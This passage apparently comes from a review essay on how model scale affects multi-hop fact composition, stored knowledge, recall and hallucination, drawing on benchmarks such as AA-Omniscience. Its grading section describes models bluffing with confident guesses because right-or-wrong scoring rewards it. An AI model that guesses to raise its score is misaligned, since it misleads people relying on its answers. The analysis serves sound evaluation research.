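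Most of these experiments added facts to models that were already trained, which may be part of the problem. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters new facts, such as a person's change of citizenship, and then asked questions that depended on those facts, such as who the head of state of that person's country was. After ordinary training, the models could name the new country but answered only 30% of the dependent questions correctly. Shi found that the part of the network that handled the second step, finding the head of state, was still using the old country. A training method that corrected this without adding parameters raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%, higher than the unmodified models achieved with facts they already knew.

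Shi's explanation doesn't cover every case, because models also fail to combine facts they have seen from the start of training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the text also included combined statements, such as the birthday of the person's friend. With the best mixture of such statements, a model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people in this group, including people who did not appear in its later question-answering training. It correctly answered only about 1% of the questions about people without combined statements, even though it could state most of the single facts about them. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people rather than a general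 method for combining facts.

Most failures seem to come from the second of the two facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that a small model could combine two facts if only the second had appeared in a combination during training, but not if only the first had. The network's early layers identified the intermediate name correctly, but the later layers had been trained on the second fact only in isolation and had learned to output answers, not look up facts. Running the text through the same layers twice largely solved this, because the second pass could use the first pass's look-up mechanism.

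That remedy may not work in harder cases. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a model that reused its layers answered almost none of the questions about intermediate names that appeared in no combined example. Two new designs answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answers. But when Zhang and Chen trained a model with one of these designs to predict every word, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

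Small models can learn to do this task almost perfectly if they see enough combinations. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on half of all possible two-step questions about a set of invented people, and it correctly answered nearly all of the other half. Almost every fact had appeared in some combination during training, unlike facts about the held-out people in Karmim and colleagues' experiment. Longer chains required far more examples. In the larger of two datasets, 20,000 training questions were enough for two steps, but three steps took 200,000 and four took 2 million. With 20 possible relationships at each step, each starting person has 400 two-step combinations and 160,000 four-step ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relationship in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough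 for four steps too.

Scientific writing probably contains many two-step connections within a speciality but few across specialities. If these results carry over, a model that answers immediately will be worst at finding the connections that people have made least often, which are also the ones readers would most want.

### Whether larger models close the gap

The earliest measurements suggested that scaling up models doesn't close the gap between knowing two facts and combining them. Press and colleagues found this gap in 2023, and Karmim and colleagues report that it persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters. Abreu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that larger models got better at the first step of combining facts but not at the second.

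Even if the gap stays constant, a larger model can answer more two-step questions because it has more facts to combine. Suppose a smaller and a larger model both fail on 40% of the two-step questions for which they know both facts, and that knowing one fact doesn't affect the chance of knowing the other. If the smaller model knows half of all single facts, it knows both facts for 25% of the questions and answers 15% correctly. If the larger model knows 90% of single facts, it knows both for 81% of the questions and answers about 49% correctly.

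Controlled experiments have mostly found that a model's size doesn't affect its ability to combine facts. Karmim and colleagues compared models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters. All three scored about 1% on two-step questions about people when the training text had no statements combining the relevant facts. The researchers argue that extra parameters can't make up for a missing training signal. But their largest model is very small by current standards, and they had to rely on the older measurements for anything bigger.

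Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, found a more limited role for size. They trained models on networks of facts with some links missing, then asked them to infer the missing links from the rest. Beyond a certain size, larger models could match the best accuracy on a given network but did not beat it, and some got worse with prolonged training. The size required rose in proportion to how hard the network was to search, measured in bits, with about one parameter needed for every 0.008 bits. By that measure, inferring facts takes far more parameters than memorising them. A very large literature might therefore need a very large model, though nobody knows how to calculate the required size for real text.

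A model may also fail to combine facts that it has been given. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) reports a test of this on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). The models read three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. They then had to give the birth year of one of the others. Guessing gets a third of these questions right, and no model reliably did better. The largest models of the standard design got about half right when there was no other text, but they lost most of their lead over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added.

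These models had received only the first stage of training, and Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning from early on. Retrieved documents can supply facts that a model's parameters lack, but the model still has to connect them, and training at this scale on ordinary web text seems to give it little ability to do so.

### Newer models and real facts

When a test uses real facts, researchers can't rule out that the answer appeared in the model's training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" appear together in so many texts that a model could answer correctly without having learned her birth year. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer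 might have appeared together in the training text.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, took similar precautions with more recent models. The questions combined facts that people rarely mention together. For example, one question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

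| Model | Two-step questions correct | Three-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

This large improvement contradicts any claim that language models cannot combine separately learned facts in one go. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling with questions such as the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Three years later, two of the models Greenblatt tested answered that question correctly 128 times out of 128. However, every model still scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

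The cause of the improvement is much less clear. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro differ in far more than size, and the older Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Extra computation while answering also helped. Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score rose from 46% to the 60% in the table when Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model more to process but no information. Greenblatt also could not turn off Gemini's written reasoning completely, and noted a small chance that some of it went undetected and inflated the scores.

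The limits on immediate answers now matter less to most users, because current models usually write out their reasoning before they respond. But all these tests are also easier in one respect than reviewing a real literature. A question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse specifies which two facts to find and in what order, whereas someone reviewing a field first has to notice that a result from one speciality bears on a problem in another. The 54,500 facts in Abreu and colleagues' artificial world can be paired in about 1.5 billion ways, and only about one pair in 10,000 forms a chain of the kind they tested. None of the experiments measured whether a model could find such pairs without being asked about them.

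The invented facts were also simpler than real findings, which come with conditions, margins of error and rival results. Each invented fact was true without qualification, and in the test of generalisation no expert contradicted another. In other ways, the invented worlds may be harder for a model than real text. Review articles, textbooks and lecture notes often bring together findings from separate papers, and models combined facts much better when they had seen them in the same document. A large model may therefore know many connections across a literature because a reviewer had already made them.

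## How much more a larger model knows

Scaling gives a model more facts to combine, even if it does not make the model better at combining them. The number of facts it gains depends on how much it can store in its parameters and how often its training text repeats each fact.

Researchers usually test stored knowledge with short questions that a model must answer without searching. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) published 1,000 of these questions, such as which university awarded David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100. They had kept questions that leading models got wrong, so the score is a poor guide to how much a model knows overall and is more useful for comparing models.

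### How much fits in the parameters

The parameters that make a model likely to put "Paris" after "The capital of France is" also help store many other facts. Because the model has no separate entry for each fact, researchers measure its total capacity, in bits. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely answers, and ten bits are enough to pick from about a thousand.

Researchers often measure a model's capacity by training it on biographies of invented people, because they then know exactly how much information the text contains. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), each person's details come to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. A model's capacity per parameter is the number of bits it can reproduce after training, divided by its number of parameters.

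Estimates of how much a language model can store run from 2 to about 4 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and a co-author got about 2 by training models on invented biographies, and *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports about 3.6 for models of the GPT design. Those GPT models memorised their training examples until they ran out of room, and only then began to learn general patterns instead. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store the details of about 42 million invented people.

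Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, questioned whether the number of facts a model can hold grows only in proportion to its parameters, as earlier experiments had suggested. They trained small models for much longer and tuned the training more carefully, and found that the part of the network that processes the text could be far smaller than the earlier results implied. But every name in their data also needed its own row in a table of parameters, and with 49,920 facts this table made up 99% of the model. With this table included, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest sets of facts, which is close to the earlier estimate.

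How much a model memorises depends heavily on repetition. As Basareh and colleagues recount, models in Allen-Zhu's experiments stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Another team estimated that memorising Wikidata, a free database of facts about people, places and things, would take about a trillion parameters, though longer training might lower that figure. Some models are already larger than this, so lack of space can't be the only reason models miss so many facts. A result that one paper reports and three others cite appears only a few times during training, unless developers train on those papers repeatedly.

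### Facts that cannot be worked out

Developers can improve a model's arithmetic without enlarging it, because one short procedure covers every sum. But a model can't work out the year a particular museum opened. If all it has stored is that the year was between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, and reasoning won't narrow them down much. The model has to guess unless it has stored the year itself, which takes about 9 bits. Li (2026) used such facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to separate what models have stored from what they can work out.

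Li assembled 1,400 questions and sorted them into seven tiers of obscurity, using six reference models of increasing ability. The smallest model could answer the questions in the first tier, only the next model and those above it could answer those in the second, and so on. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh. Many of the harder questions are about when an institution was founded. Others require the model to give a computer scientist's research area and name a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work.

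Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. The gain was 7 points in the easiest tier, where even small models did well, 30 in the fourth and only 2 in the seventh. The average gain was steady partly because Li used models of increasing size to define the tiers. A different mix of questions could change how quickly scores rise with model size.

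Li also compared models of the same size released at different times, which helps separate the effect of size from other changes in how developers build models. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. On GPQA Diamond, a test that depends heavily on scientific reasoning, they rose by about 2 points a month. Better training methods made models of the same size much better at reasoning but hardly any better at recalling obscure facts, so storing more of those facts in a model seems to require more parameters.

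Longer reasoning helped only a little. In 30 pairs of otherwise similar models, the version that reasoned before answering scored 2.3 points higher on average. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, and it disappeared in the hardest tier.

These results deserve some caution because Li produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days and published them without outside review, as he acknowledged in reply to a LessWrong post. That post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis in 2026 and judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. It also found that Li's estimates of the undisclosed sizes of commercial models depended heavily on the scoring rule. Its corrections lowered his estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The lack of improvement over time held up in every version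 of the reanalysis. Li then removed 89 questions and simplified the scoring, which changed the gain per tenfold increase in model size only slightly, from 14.7 points to 15.9. Under the new rule, a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know, so very cautious models may know more than their scores suggest.

The questions about computer scientists give some idea of which specialists' work a model learns. On average, 7% of models recognised a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognised one with at least 10,000. But citations and a related measure of publication record explained only about a third of the variation. Models recognised researchers in programming languages more than twice as often as researchers in computer architecture, although the architecture researchers had slightly more citations. People whose names were attached to a widely used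 tool were also recognised more often than their citations would predict.

Li attributes these differences to tutorials, course notes and blog posts, which repeat some names far more often than others. He did not count such texts in the training data, so this is a guess. If he is right, what a model knows about a field depends on these texts as well as on the research itself, and experts might find that the model gives some parts of the field too much weight and others too little.

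### How size and the amount written combine

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the subject. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues combined this effect with the effect of model size in a single formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from health to biometric voter registration. The models produced 8,913 references, some real, some invented and some a mixture of both.

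The SourceVerify service looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, publication and identifier with real records. Another language model judged whether the work was relevant to the topic. The quality score, from 0 to 1, was accuracy multiplied by relevance. Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors tested it against human reviewers and left out his ratings. Its results matched the reviewers' 94.4% of the time, and it never classified an invented reference as real.

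To find the formula, Smith and colleagues used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use every parameter for each word:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly publications, and P is the number of parameters. The formula fits the published results if P is in billions. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It rises slowly near either end and steeply in the middle.

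For climate change, with 1.2 million works, and a model with 8 billion parameters, the three terms are 1.34, 2.80 and −5.19. They add up to −1.05, which σ turns into a quality of 0.26. The same calculation for other sizes and topics gives:

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria (1,331 works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
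|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Increasing model size from 8 to 405 billion parameters raises quality by 0.55 on climate change and by about 0.3 on rural school dropout. A further increase to 1.6 trillion adds more on rural school dropout (about 0.2) than on climate change (about 0.1), where there is little left to gain.

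The last row extrapolates beyond the model sizes used to fit the formula, but we can compare it with one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses only some of them for each word. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a popular topic, and 0.43 on rural school dropout, an obscure one. The formula is almost exactly right for climate change but overestimates the score for rural school dropout.

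Smith and colleagues explain the formula by proposing that a network stores more facts than it can keep separate, so the facts interfere with one another. Extra parameters reduce the interference, and frequent mentions make a fact strong enough to stand out from it. Their data fit this account but don't rule out others.

The papers that larger models recalled correctly also tended to have fewer citations. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 806 for the version with 405 billion, and 589 for a variant with further training. The true difference may be larger, because about 10% of the recalled works had no confident match in OpenAlex, and those were probably obscure. Still, a paper with 589 citations is well known in most fields. A request for ten relevant references also favors the best-known ones, so the models may be able to recall some obscure papers that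 they didn't list.

When models ran out of real references, they gave plausible false ones. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and could not confirm 42%. For the 405-billion-parameter version, it fully confirmed 72% and could not confirm 13%. Most of the rest had errors or needed a human to decide. References that mix true and false details are harder to spot than pure inventions, because a search for the title may well find a real paper.

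Size and topic together explain about 60% of the variation in quality, and differences in training may explain much of the rest. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.61, while the newer Llama 3.3, at the same size, scored 0.45. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, higher than Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion, which scored 0.22. Although the trend across many models is strong, a larger model is not always more knowledgeable than a smaller one.

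The effect of the topic is harder to interpret. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each paper appeared in the training text, and the number of works on a topic is only a rough substitute for that. A model asked about climate change can choose ten famous papers from over a million, but only 32 works in OpenAlex match rural school dropout prevention. Some of the gap between the topics may come from having fewer correct answers to choose from. The test also used only English references and one wording of the request, so its coefficients may not apply to other kinds of facts.

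### Recognising a subject and knowing its details

A correct reference shows that a model knows a paper exists, but a synthesis also needs to report what is in it. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested both levels of knowledge in 25 models. It asked them for overviews of about 200 words on subjects picked at random from Wikidata. Each overview had to include three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, birthplace and children. Automated checks first tested whether the overview matched the subject and, if it did, checked the three details, counting missing ones as errors.

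Among attempted answers, the share that failed to match the subject fell from 55% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% for the larger commercial models. Errors in the details fell much less, from about 52% to about 27%. The commercial models differ from the smaller ones in more than size, but two versions of Llama 3.1 show almost the same pattern. From the version with 8 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, failures to match the subject fell from 44% to 11%, and errors in the details fell from 52% to 27%.

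The comparison probably understates how much larger models improve at knowing details, because the check looked at details only when the overview matched the subject. Small models therefore mostly faced questions about famous subjects, while larger models recognised more subjects and had to supply details about more obscure ones. The automated check agreed with human judges 79% of the time on subjects and 88% on details.

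Even so, about 40% of the more capable models' answers had exactly one of the three details wrong or missing. A reader who sees that an overview has the right subject and two correct details has little reason to doubt the third. Similarly, a research summary could describe a trial accurately except for the dose.

Li found a similar gap between names and dates. On questions about obscure institutions and places, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Thousands of texts may name a famous bridge, but only a few say when it opened. A model needs to see each detail repeatedly to learn it, so a subject's fame helps little with details that people rarely mention. For instance, papers that cite a clinical trial are more likely to repeat its main result than its rules for excluding patients.

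### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

A model may have a fact stored in its parameters and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared and let it continue, or asked about the fact right after that text. They then asked four ordinary questions about the fact, two of them in reverse. For example, a model that can say where Oasis played its first gig may not be able to say which band played its first gig there. To count as knowing the fact, a model had to answer all four correctly in more than half of its attempts.

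In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had stored 15% of the facts tested, and the model with 27 billion had stored 77%. The larger models more often failed to recall facts they had stored, partly because they had stored many more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 26 to 34% of them when they answered immediately.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. When it answered immediately, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63% of the rare ones. For these models and facts, recalling stored facts was a larger problem than storing them. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed failures on rare facts to limited capacity.

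Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall immediately, at least in models designed to reason this way. It helped with only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Differences between the tests could explain why the benefit was only 2.3 points in Li's. Calderon and colleagues required a model to succeed on four questions in both directions, which left more failures for reasoning to repair, and the leading models had stored nearly all of the facts. Li asked each question once, and his hardest tiers included many facts that the models had probably never stored. In both tests, reasoning helped much less when the model had not stored the fact.

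Reverse questions matter for reviewing research because a reviewer often starts from a problem and looks for relevant studies. A model may list a drug's side effects correctly but omit that drug when asked which drugs cause one of them. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed the order. In multiple-choice tests, the models did about as well on reverse questions as on forward ones, or better. They seem to have stored the connection but had trouble recalling the answer without seeing it among the choices.

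In a Google Research summary of *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) concluded that further gains in accuracy may come less from scaling than from better use of what models have already stored. This is convincing for Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training text and whose facts often appear elsewhere, but less so for the research literature. Even the least viewed Wikipedia pages are about subjects that someone thought worth an encyclopedia article, while many findings appear only in one paper and a few that cite it. In Li's seventh tier, the leading models answered only 22 to 28% of questions correctly, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Nobody has yet used Calderon and Yona's test to check whether models have stored the findings of obscure scientific papers but fail to recall them, so it is unclear how many of these findings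 better recall could recover.

### The price of the long tail

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, to reach a quality of 0.90 on a rare topic, rural school dropout. The rounded coefficients in their formula give about 33 trillion. For climate change, the same formula gives only about 1.3 trillion. Both estimates for rural school dropout extrapolate far beyond the largest model used to fit the curve, which had 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower than predicted on that topic, which suggests that the real requirement could be higher.

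The formula also implies that a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. A developer has to double the size of the whole model for each further tenfold drop in the number of works. Most research topics are closer in size to bed nets or rural school dropout than to climate change.

Part of the cost may be avoidable. Many recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, use only a small share of their parameters for each word. In Li's data, the total number of parameters was a better predictor of these models' knowledge than the number in use. According to the LessWrong post, this is partly because the number in use varied so little between models. If the finding holds, a developer can increase a model's capacity for facts without making each answer proportionally more expensive. Smith and colleagues also expect better-chosen training text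 to help most with facts that a model can almost recall.

As the theory suggested, a larger model's wider coverage helps most when it is compared with an expert across many fields. No individual knows the leading papers on health, energy, elections and malaria as well as a model that averages around 0.8 across all 24 topics. But a specialist spends much of her time on papers with few citations and details that other authors seldom repeat, which are the last things a model learns as it is scaled up. She could read all 32 works on preventing rural school dropout in a few weeks, and a much smaller model could look them up when it answers.

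## Whether larger models recognise what they do not know

No model stores the answer to every question, and when it lacks one it can either decline or guess. Storing facts and declining at the right moments are separate abilities. The share of questions a model answers wrongly is the share it can't answer correctly multiplied by the fraction of those it answers anyway. Scaling lowers the first number. Raising accuracy from 40% to 70% would halve the wrong answers, from 36% of all questions to 18%, even if the model were no better at declining and still guessed on 60% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

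### Why a good predictor makes things up

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that next-word training can produce falsehoods even when the training text contains none. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as birthdays or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the text's only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses these one-off facts to estimate how many facts the text has missed. By this method, the chance that the next birthday statement is about a person whose birthday isn't in the text is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

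A model that predicts well must therefore keep about 20% of its probability for birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to tell which of the unseen statements are true, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. The model uses the same probabilities when it writes, so about 20% of the birthdays it produces will be wrong. In general:

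hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − small terms

Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false alternatives outnumber true ones.

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. More text helps only if it lowers the share of facts that appear exactly once, and Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data this share changes little as the collection grows.

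The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, or about facts that appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala count most scholarly references among those facts, because CVs and indexes repeat them. Invented references then need another explanation, such as a model having too little capacity. That would fit Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models invent fewer references.

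*Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in this framework is anything the source documents could contain, whether or not it is true. A popular misconception would therefore count as a fact, and a correct conclusion that no source had drawn would count as a hallucination.

### Judging a statement and producing one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to other kinds of error by comparing writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. In their hypothetical test, half the statements are valid and half are falsehoods picked at random from E possible ones. Any model can act as the judge by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E and rejecting the rest.

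The judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of falsehoods. If the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the falsehoods, the model puts more than a of its total probability on those a × E statements. If the judge also wrongly rejects a share b of the valid statements, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text, a calibrated model gives all statements at or below 1/E about as much total probability as the training text does, which is b. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/E, so when falsehoods vastly outnumber valid statements, almost all of b also goes to falsehoods.

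When it writes, the model therefore produces falsehoods at a rate of at least about a + b. The judge's error rate on the test is (a + b)/2, since each kind of statement makes up half of it. With V for the number of valid statements and δ for miscalibration, this gives:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

If the judge is wrong on 10% of the test, the model's rate of false statements will be at least about 20% minus the two corrections.

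Size can reduce only some of the judge's errors. One kind occurs when the model is too weak to learn a pattern that exists. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has over 600 billion parameters, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered either two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted correctly. Another kind occurs when there is no pattern to learn. For these errors, Kalai and colleagues derived the earlier bound again and extended it to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know".

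Kalai and colleagues disagree with commentators who have concluded from such results that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a database of answers and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would predict human text very poorly, so the bound would not constrain it. The bound applies to models that have only been trained to predict the next word, and developers can train them further to state fewer falsehoods, though this makes them somewhat less calibrated.

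OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 in 2023 fit this account. Before the later training, GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, and afterwards the match was worse. This result covers only one old model answering questions with four options, but it suggests that a model's probabilities can reflect its limits fairly accurately and that later training can make them less accurate. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was accurate.

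### How grading rewards a guess

Many models still bluff even though they may hold some information about their own limits, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

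They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline.

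Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it guessed less. They also concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because it treats small and large errors alike and ignores hedged answers. They argue that retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

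Grading has begun to change. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main ranking of models so that accuracy on a knowledge test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations on the same test counts for 5%. Even that small weight can discourage guessing. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly. If the second component falls point for point as the hallucination rate rises, one more guess raises the model's combined score only when its chance of being right is above about 77%.

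### Accuracy and hallucination on the same questions

The knowledge test in that ranking is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The models can't search, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

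Another model grades each response as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Three figures come from these counts:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate in the same way. Correct answers are not in its denominator, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. The following numbers are invented, for three imaginary models that each face 1,000 questions and give no partly correct answers:

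| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 600 | 300 | 100 | 75% | 30 | 67% |
| Cautious | 400 | 60 | 540 | 10% | 34 | 87% |
| Learned | 900 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 85 | 95% |

Cautious answers 200 fewer questions correctly than Bold but has a higher net score, because it makes 240 fewer false statements. Learned has five times Cautious's hallucination rate but makes fewer false statements, because it lacks the answer to so few questions.

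Jackson and colleagues found real pairs of models like Bold and Cautious. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. By the formula, their net scores were about −10 and −6, so Haiku came out ahead despite answering fewer than half as many questions correctly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best was Claude 4.1 Opus, at 4.8.

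Among models with published sizes, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a higher net score than some larger models. A later version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, one of the smallest models, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can answer few questions correctly, so it must have reached 1% by declining almost all the others.

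A low rate alone therefore does not show that a model is useful. Even the net score can favour a model that declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. Such a model would avoid false claims only by leaving out all the knowledge a synthesis should cover.

### The leading models in late 2026

The most capable models still differ enormously in how often they guess:

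| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the OpenAI figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026).

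These rates are a poor measure of how much the models know. GPT-6.2 Astra is more accurate on this test than every other model except Claude Fable 5.2. If it gets two-thirds of the questions right, a rate of 59% means it answers about 20% of all questions wrongly.

Published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and mostly declined the rest. They also imply that Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. So about 93% of Carbon's full answers were right, compared with 76% of Fable 5.1's.

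The better model for writing a synthesis depends on what happens after a model declines to answer. A reader with no other source might prefer Fable 5.1's extra correct answers. If the system can search, declining is a useful signal to do so. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models may suit such systems even when they have less knowledge.

The gap between companies is strong evidence that training matters here. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the test's previous accuracy record by 14 points and had a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. These results imply a hallucination rate of about 85%. Within a year, Gemini 4 Argon had cut the rate to 4%, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall improvement to lower hallucination. Argon's successor, Carbon, scores higher overall but guesses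 more. Google has not published the models' sizes, so outsiders cannot tell how much scaling contributed, but the fall in hallucination from Gemini 3 Pro to Argon is far larger than the comparisons by size would predict.

The best net score has risen from 4.8 to 54, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. So models have become much more reliable on this kind of question, at least when their developers train them to decline to answer.

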